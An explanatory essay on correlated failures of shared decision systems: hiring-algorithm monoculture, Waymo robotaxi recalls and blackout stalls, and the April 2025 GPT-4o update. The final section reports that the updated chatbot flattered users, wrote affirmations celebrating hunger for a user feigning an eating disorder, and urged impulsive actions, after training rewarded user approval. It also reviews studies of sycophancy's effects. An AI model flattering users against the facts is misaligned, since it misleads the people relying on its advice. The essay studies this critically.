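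If both firms use the algorithm, Dana goes without a job 10% of the time. If both use interviewers who err independently, she goes without one only when both overlook her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Eli always gets a job, so the two hires are worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 on average with the algorithm and 1 + 0.96 × 10 = 10.6 with the interviewers.

Each firm would still choose the algorithm. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire, assuming the firm is equally likely to hire first or second.

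| | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an interviewer | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each ends up with 5.00 instead of 5.30. The algorithm is better for the firm that hires first, but a second firm using the same algorithm adds no new information. If the list has missed Dana, the second firm misses her too, whereas a separate interviewer would probably have noticed her. The total would be highest, at 10.8, if one firm used the algorithm and the other used an interviewer, but the firm with the interviewer would then do slightly better by switching.

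Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any way of producing imperfect rankings that meets two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The second is that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt, even though together they would do better if both used the human evaluators.

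These conditions don't always hold. If the typical mistake is to rank Finn first, ahead of Dana and Eli, independent lists give the firms two chances to make it. When each list has a 10% chance of containing that mistake, Finn is hired 10% of the time if the firms share a list and 19% of the time if they use independent ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that in one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference. In another model, a firm choosing among 15 candidates does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own.

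The loss may be small even when the conditions hold. It is about 4% in one of their examples with three candidates. In another, with three firms and candidates worth between 0 and 1, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof that when firms freely choose their rankings, the best possible total value is at most twice what they achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a fixed limit on the loss under a natural assumption about the rankings, but shows that there is no limit if the rankings can violate that assumption freely.

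The benefit of separate judgement can be much larger with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated quality is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. If the firms judge separately, an applicant gets a job whenever their highest score is above the cutoff. A single score may easily rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one, but over many independent scores the stronger applicant's highest score is almost certain to be higher. As the number of firms grows, they collectively hire only the best applicants, even though no firm judges well or shares information. If all firms use the same score, adding more firms does not improve who gets hired.

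This result also requires very large errors to be rare enough. If they are common, some weak applicants will get one wildly inflated score and be hired because of it. Hedden and Raghavan note that, in the limit, separate judgement then does no better than picking people at random.

### A fixed number of jobs

In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture does not leave more people without a job, although many critics worry that it does. If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, 500 go without however the firms choose. When firms share a score, the cutoff is lower because applicants no longer have several chances to get a high score.

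Hedden and Raghavan use this point to reject the objection. An applicant turned down by one firm can still be hired by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because the first firm's choice is no longer available. The runner-up at the first firm is the top candidate at the second. Firms keep going down the list until they have filled their jobs.

This applies to pymetrics even though it had a fixed pass mark of 0.5. An average of about 1,400 applications per position passed, presumably for far fewer jobs, so employers can rarely have left a job empty because too few people passed the games. A different filter would mostly have changed who got the jobs.

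The argument assumes that hiring runs smoothly. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms using the same algorithm tend to interview the same people, most of whom can accept only one offer. A platform that serves all the firms could reduce wasted interviews by telling each firm how many others are interviewing an applicant. Without that information, some searches may fail and jobs may stay open longer.

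Monoculture can benefit applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under a shared score gets it at their favourite firm, because a score above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them. Extra applications also bring no advantage in the model, which helps people who can't send many. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions data in which students who sent 15 or more applications were two and a half times as likely to have attended a private high school. At pymetrics, extra applications did help, but less than they would have if the employers' decisions had been independent, so the company's clients formed a partial monoculture.

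Even if the number of people without jobs stays the same, monoculture could leave out a particular racial group. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this risk depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, using many different ones is safer, because they may disfavour different groups. If none does, a single algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture could still do so by accident. The pymetrics results lie between these extremes. The models for about 11% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, so a Black applicant assessed by one of them could often find a better chance at another position. Using one fair model for all 1,746 positions would have avoided the adverse impact, but if that model were biased, Black applicants would have had no better chance at any of the others.

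The exclusion objection is stronger when the same people stay out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent job performance, so a person's rank can change. That reply is less convincing for pymetrics, because its models used only the games and applicants could not replay them for 330 days. Someone who completed a training course in the meantime would have kept their old results.

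Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, argues that consideration by a human being is an opportunity in itself. On this view, people rejected by every filter could reasonably object to the system if an easy alternative would spread the rejections more widely, and Creel favours some randomness in screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a filter is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They seem right about a single round of hiring. Over a year, however, the distribution of rejections matters, because ten rejections can make one person give up looking for work, while ten people rejected once each will mostly apply again.

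### Candidates whom nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection concerns learning. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform ignore a good candidate, the platform may lower its estimate of the candidate's quality and stop showing the profile. Nobody then hires the candidate, so nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. Recruiters who judge separately make different initial guesses, so one of them may give the candidate a chance. The planner who acts on the same guess everywhere likewise never learns whether the alternative would have worked.

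They tested the idea in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. In each round, every firm hired the best remaining candidate according to its current estimates, and all firms then learned how well every hire had performed. Firms that began with separate information made better hires over the whole period than firms that began with one shared sample. Their hiring also produced better evidence, since an observer who saw all the data at the end would have misjudged fewer candidates. This happened even though firms that share a ranking have to try people further down the list.

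An ensemble, in which the firms pooled all their initial information into one shared estimate, removed most of the disadvantage. Firms using it made better hires than separate firms and learned roughly as much. More generally, a central system that has every separate judgement can always match the results of polyculture by simulating it. In practice, though, collecting those judgements would require employers to do the work they bought the algorithm to avoid.

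pymetrics could easily have averaged the scores of its 495 models, but this would not have created the kind of ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan simulated. Their firms had separate observations of each candidate. The pymetrics models all used the same games, so an average might reduce differences that came from the training employees but would keep any error in the applicant's results. A second kind of test would probably add more information than another hundred models.

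### Scores without job performance

In the pymetrics data, a person who failed at one position was much more likely than chance to fail at others. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of how well the models predicted this, so we can't tell whether those failures were mistakes. The people whom every model rejected may have been unsuitable, or they may have been like Dana in the two-firm example. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the clients collectively hired worse people than they would have with separate tests.

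More applications of the same kind would not provide the missing evidence, because employers rarely see rejected applicants at work. An employer could get it by letting a random sample of applicants through the filter, as Bana recommends, and comparing their later performance with that of the people the model chose. If the low scorers did just as well, the screening had no value for that job and the systemic rejection was unnecessary.

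The racial findings are easier to act on. Under American law, an investigator can find adverse impact at a position without first showing that the rejected applicants would have been good at the job. A vendor can run the same test on each model before selling it, and an employer can ask for the result for its own positions instead of an average across other employers' positions.

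## Robotaxi fleets: one driving system in thousands of cars

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Its sensors record the street around it, and its software predicts what other road users will do, then steers, brakes or waits. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless cars in the United States in November 2026. Each car runs one of two generations of the same driving system.

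Each car responds to what its own sensors detect, so it has much of the local knowledge that a central planner lacks. But a fault in the shared software can appear on any street where Waymo operates. Driving mistakes are easier to recognise than hiring mistakes, because employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Driving past a stopped school bus is plainly a mistake, and the bus may have a camera that records it.

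### Cars that drove past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop signals on, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this, but they also had features that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two aims began to clash in a new way after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to make room while the red lights were still flashing.

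The software had detected the bus, so sharper sensors would not have helped. It wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, then prioritised the less important aim of not blocking it. Waymo changed the priorities so that a car should stay where it is even if it calculates that it is blocking the bus. This was sensible because no prediction method will always be right.

The filing and NHTSA's own records give these dates:

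- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo puts the August release into general use.
- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first known case.
- **25 September:** A Waymo car receives the first of 12 citations that the company traced to the fault.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause. On 17 October NHTSA opens an investigation of its own, after a car in Atlanta drove around a bus while pupils were getting off.
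- **30 October:** A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs the fix in steps on all 3,067 affected cars. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November.
- **2 December:** Waymo decides to file a recall, and does so on 10 December.

Waymo had already fixed the cars when it filed the recall, and none of them had to go to a garage. The company took 38 days after the first known case to find the fault and decide on a fix, then another 18 to test the fix and install it across the fleet. NHTSA estimated in October that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. The fault caused no collisions.

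Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. It complained that five came after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. In one of those five, a pupil was still in the road. The five cases may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since installation took until 17 November, but that cannot explain a 20th citation on 1 December, which Community Impact (2025) reported. The Independent later put the total at 24.

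The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company on 24 November whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service during those hours because it believed the updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

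On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, then contacted remote assistance, the staff who advise cars from a distance. It sent them a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. November's fix could not have prevented this, because the wrong answer came from a person. Five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo may be right that human drivers set a low standard.

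In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The fix therefore did not end the problem. It may still have made such incidents rarer, because the faulty release was in general use for only about two months, while the agency's count covered almost a year afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so later changes may have worked better.

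### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

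According to SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, officials told a public hearing in March 2026 that somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand in at least 63 cases. The city's emergency crews did this at least twice. The officials also said that one or more cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others had blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo was also slow to answer its telephone line for emergency services, and the city once waited almost an hour.

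The authority also writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". This figure probably counts separate stalls, with some cars stopping several times. Waymo had 3,067 driverless cars nationwide that month, and the Bay Area accounted for about 30% of their cumulative driverless miles by June 2026. If the cars were spread in the same proportion, about 930 of them were there. This is an inference from mileage, however, and the authority may have meant 1,500 different cars, as its wording literally says.

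### Why the queue grew so fast

A remote assistance service that is well staffed for normal days can still fail within minutes. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote assistants, and each request takes one minute of an assistant's time. The assistants can then answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car needs help once every four hours on average, which makes 200 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 14, so it will practically never reach 600. A manager might well conclude from these figures that the company employs too many assistants.

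Now suppose that in a blackout each moving car asks for help every 20 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour. The queue stops growing at some point, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the assistants can answer. Write N for the number of cars, C for the requests that the assistants can answer in an hour, and λ for the requests that each moving car sends in an hour. Once Nλ is larger than C,

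cars waiting = N − C/λ

and the average wait in hours is that number divided by C. Here 800 − 600/3 = 600 cars wait, for an hour each.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Assistants | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (normal day) | 10 | about 3 | about 1 minute |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 3 (blackout) | 10 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| 3 (blackout) | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
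| 0.5 (blackout, after a software update) | 10 | about 7 | about 1 minute |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stuck. An update that lets cars handle most unlit traffic signals without requesting help from staff removes the queue. Waymo chose this remedy and sent every car information about regional power cuts so that it would pause less. But staff then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so if the software misjudges some kind of junction with unlit signals, it will more often act on that mistake without anyone having a chance to object.

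The invented numbers matter less than the assumption that cars need help at different times. That is usually true, which is why ten assistants can serve 800 cars. In the blackout, the cars needed help at the same time because they ran the same software and met the same problem. Human drivers met the same dark signals and added to the gridlock, but they did not have to wait for remote staff to reply. City officials could not do this calculation with real figures because Waymo would not tell them how many remote staff it has for each car.

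Real queues can be worse than the formula implies. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A remote assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to proceed when it cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for help. Smith suggests that companies should manage such cars as one system instead of separately. He also points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, no car could have received remote help.

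### Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, as others had earlier in San Francisco. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Separate breakdowns cannot plausibly explain this. If each of 1,000 cars broke down independently about once a year, around three would stop on an average day, and a day with 100 breakdowns would essentially never happen.

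The cars almost certainly stopped for a shared reason, but their number alone isn't enough to tell whether the fault was in their software, a central server or a network connection. The remedy depends on the cause. An update can correct the software, but a car that loses contact with a server needs a way to get off the road without help.

China later paused permits for robotaxis. Such a pause does harm if it also holds back companies whose software did not fail. Still, a regulator who doesn't yet know the cause of a failure has some reason to suspect that other fleets have the same weakness.

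### Floods, cones and closed lanes

Waymo's record in 2026 shows both fast correction and repeated error. On 20 April an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its cars from places and times with a high risk of such flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). However, the restriction only kept cars away from the danger, and in May the company was still working on software to handle it.

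Freeway construction zones proved harder. Waymo cars drove into zones that were closed to traffic 13 times, on three days in April and May. In Phoenix, one car drove past signs for a closed ramp on 11 April and five did so on 19 April. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area cases to software that failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second explanation, as in the school-bus fault, a usually sensible aim overrode a more important one.

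This clustering is an example of correlated error, since cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones. In principle, a fleet could use the first car's mistake to warn the others within minutes, but on 18 May no warning stopped the other six.

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area cases. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Rivers reports that it recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one of the eight, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101. Around the same time, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate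 280.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before they may return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway service in its other markets, though the order did not require it to. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

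Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering all 4,488 cars. One (NHTSA number 26E086) concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no final repair at the end of the month. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a case in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had already completed the update for that fault on 6 November.

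These recalls suggest that finding a repair that works is now harder and slower than distributing it. Waymo can change every car within days or weeks, and can impose a temporary restriction within hours. But if an update fixes only some of the causes of a problem, the others remain in every car.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets. Waymo compared its cars' crashes over about 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. The first two columns of the table give Waymo's results, and the other two give approximate totals calculated by division.

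| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes rests on enough cases to be convincing. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because a total of about three could easily be higher or lower by chance. Even if the underlying risk were three times as high, with nine such crashes expected over the same distance, the reduction would still be about 84%. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts point to limits, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

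The comparison has two other limits that are relevant to the recalls. Waymo says its human benchmark is for surface streets, so the comparison cannot show whether the cars are safer than people on freeways, where California found them hazardous. Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a crash. The original school-bus fault and the closed-lane incidents in November's recall caused no collisions. The table also would not count any harm to the patient who waited 40 more minutes for an ambulance.

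### How a safer fleet can carry a new risk

A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still be at risk of simultaneous failure. The crash rate depends mostly on how the system handles ordinary traffic, which it meets millions of times. The risk of simultaneous failure depends on what the cars share, such as a software release, a pool of remote staff or a mobile network, so reducing crashes does not automatically reduce it. For example, a power cut could leave hundreds of robotaxis waiting for the same ten remote staff, even if the cars rarely crash. Human drivers, whether careful or not, do not depend on shared staff in this way.

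Waymo's cars avoided about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, or about 320 a year at two million miles a week. To cancel that benefit, a shared fault that struck once a year would have to cause about 320 extra injury crashes before anyone stopped the cars. That is more than one crash for every ten of the 3,067 cars Waymo had in late 2025, and no recorded fault has come close to that number. Judged by injuries from crashes alone, replacing average drivers with this fleet is clearly worthwhile, even with a considerable allowance for shared faults.

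But a good track record over 270 million miles is weak evidence about rare faults that all the cars share. The relevant sample is the number of software releases and citywide emergencies the fleet has been through, which is small. San Francisco's blackout counts as one observation, no matter how many signals the cars crossed that day. The August 2025 release is another. Waymo tests new software and introduces it gradually, but that release reached general use before the company saw the first known case of the fault.

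The harm from stopped cars also grows faster than their number. Traffic can drive around one stalled robotaxi, and a crew can collect it. When dozens stall together, they block the detours too, and the retrieval crews get stuck in the jam. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout, because it could cut power and communications just when ambulances needed the roads most. Smith and Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and people who have come to depend on automated cars.

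That dependence is still limited. When Waymo withdrew from freeways in November, passengers could take a slower route or another taxi. Claims Journal has carried reports that the company plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. As a city relies more on such a fleet, taking every car off the road at once becomes more disruptive, and the operator is more tempted to keep the cars running while engineers look for a fault. Waymo's refusal to pause around Austin's schools in 2025, when it had about 3,000 cars nationally, was an early example of that choice.

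## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training a chatbot on user approval

A robotaxi's mistakes are usually easy to see, but a chatbot's can be easier to miss because people are often pleased when it praises their bad plans. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means supporting a user's claim or plan when the facts justify a correction or a warning.

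### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. It did not announce the update because it expected users to find the change subtle. Users soon complained that ChatGPT agreed with them about everything. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT wrote them. In its second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

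By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem somewhat. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the full update for roughly two days before the first correction, and the whole episode lasted about five days.

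The older version could be sycophantic too. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* mentions people whose relatives believed that ChatGPT confirmed their religious delusions, in some cases before the update.

### One adviser for 500 million people

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They were free to ignore its advice, but many people act on advice, and one round of training changed the advice they all received. Without a shared model, the same change would have required millions of friends and colleagues to become less candid in the same week. A chatbot with this many users therefore counts as a centralised decision system.

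The fault also took a different form for each user. Robodebt's averaging rule made the same kind of mistake in every case, whereas flattery pushes people towards whatever they already favour. ChatGPT could praise one user's wish to leave a job and another's wish to stay. Such a fault is hard to detect in aggregate figures. The number of people who left their jobs that week might not have changed, even if many of them made the wrong choice.

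### From a thumbs-up to a different model

OpenAI's description of its training comes down to these steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, and train it further on examples of ideal answers.
2. They give it a prompt, and it writes several candidate answers.
3. Several reward signals score each answer. They measure, for example, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.
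4. The scores are weighted and added up to give each answer a total.
5. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with high totals become more likely and answers with low totals less likely, then repeats the process with other prompts.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The first account describes these ratings as a normal part of training, so it is not quite clear how much of this was new. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

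Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One candidate answer warns that most of the money could be lost, and the other praises the user's courage. Write w for the share of the total that depends on user approval, so that

total = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

| | Main signal | User approval | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
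| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer at the smaller weight and the flattering one at the larger weight, although the answers and their scores on both signals stay the same. The preference changes when w passes 0.375.

The example also suggests how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. OpenAI had tested its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data separately, and each had looked beneficial. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64.

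### Do people's ratings favour flattery?

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, but the evidence on human ratings is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three sets of human choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more validating than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons and less validating in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. Some of this preference for validation was justified, because the users' claims were often correct.

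But when Arena users made false claims about morals or relationships, validating answers led by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which recruited people from five countries compared answers, validating answers trailed by 2.3 points on the same kind of claim. Whether ratings reward flattery therefore depends partly on who gives them and what question the raters are answering. People who press a thumbs-up button are probably more like the Arena voters, since they too are judging answers about their own lives.

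Even a small lead can have a large effect, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. This is Goodhart's law, with approval as the proxy for good advice. Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges told to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down.

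ChatGPT's memory of users may also have contributed. OpenAI said this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in other models. Across 14 of them, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

### Which evidence OpenAI overruled

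Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

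OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, just as the health-risk algorithm did well on a test of predicting cost.

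A later experiment suggests that such a trial can reveal little. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different written instructions and tested whether it answered factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. They then had about 400 people use one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails.

| Instructions | Correct answers under pressure | How people rated it |
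|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| None | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering version |
| Agree with the user, even against the facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The participants did not see the factual test, so they had no direct way to notice the wrong answers. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no direct way to notice them either. A company that chose among these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

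Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release warned that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update. Software developer Simon Willison considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

OpenAI could have asked the testers to work out what was bothering them before it released the update. This is easier to say in hindsight, and a company that held back every model that somebody found odd would release very little. But the check would have delayed an update that OpenAI considered subtle by perhaps a few days, which would have been a reasonable precaution for a product with 500 million users.

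OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first account of the update, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Offering that choice could undermine the other measures, because some people will choose a personality that flatters them.

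### Why users complained about a model that testers liked

Users in the trial liked the update, yet within days people were complaining about it. OpenAI attributed this to relying too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy one compliment but find a week of them irritating or suspicious. The trial was also small, and most people who liked the new version had no reason to post about it, so the complaints don't show that most users disliked it.

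People don't seem to tire of subtler flattery. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, others with a neutral or a challenging one, and a control group used no chatbot. Those with the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. OpenAI may have heard about the April fault so soon only because the flattery was so crude.

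### Effects on people's judgement

Studies of flattering models disagree about how much harm they do, and much of the disagreement depends on what each study compares them with.

The largest effects of sycophancy come from conversations about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot. One version endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved. People who used the endorsing version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again.

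This experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference may exist because criticism made one group humbler. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a flattering chatbot against a neutral one with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the flattered group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. The questions differed between the two studies, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Still, the harm from flattery seems likely to be smaller when measured against a neutral adviser than against a critical one.

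*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, conversations with flattering models left people with more extreme views and more certain of them. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that ordinary models, which weren't instructed to flatter, had no effect on attitudes in that study.

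Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best test of whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more supportive.

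The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions was about a fifth narrower than among people who decided alone. It would have widened if people had simply followed the chatbot, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would widen. People apparently learned things they had overlooked from the other 38% of the considerations, and their answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. With the more supportive chatbot, the gap was about as wide as without any advice.

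A moderately flattering chatbot can still be a useful adviser, but more flattery makes it less useful. When a user asks about savings, the chatbot can supply facts, however politely it puts them. It can correct less in a user's account of a quarrel, because it has only one side of the story. The April update probably did more harm in conversations about quarrels than in those about factual questions.

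The three-week study also found that people with the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent as much time with other people as before. No single decision would reveal this difference. It is small, but it matters more when one product has hundreds of millions of users.

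### Sycophancy in current models

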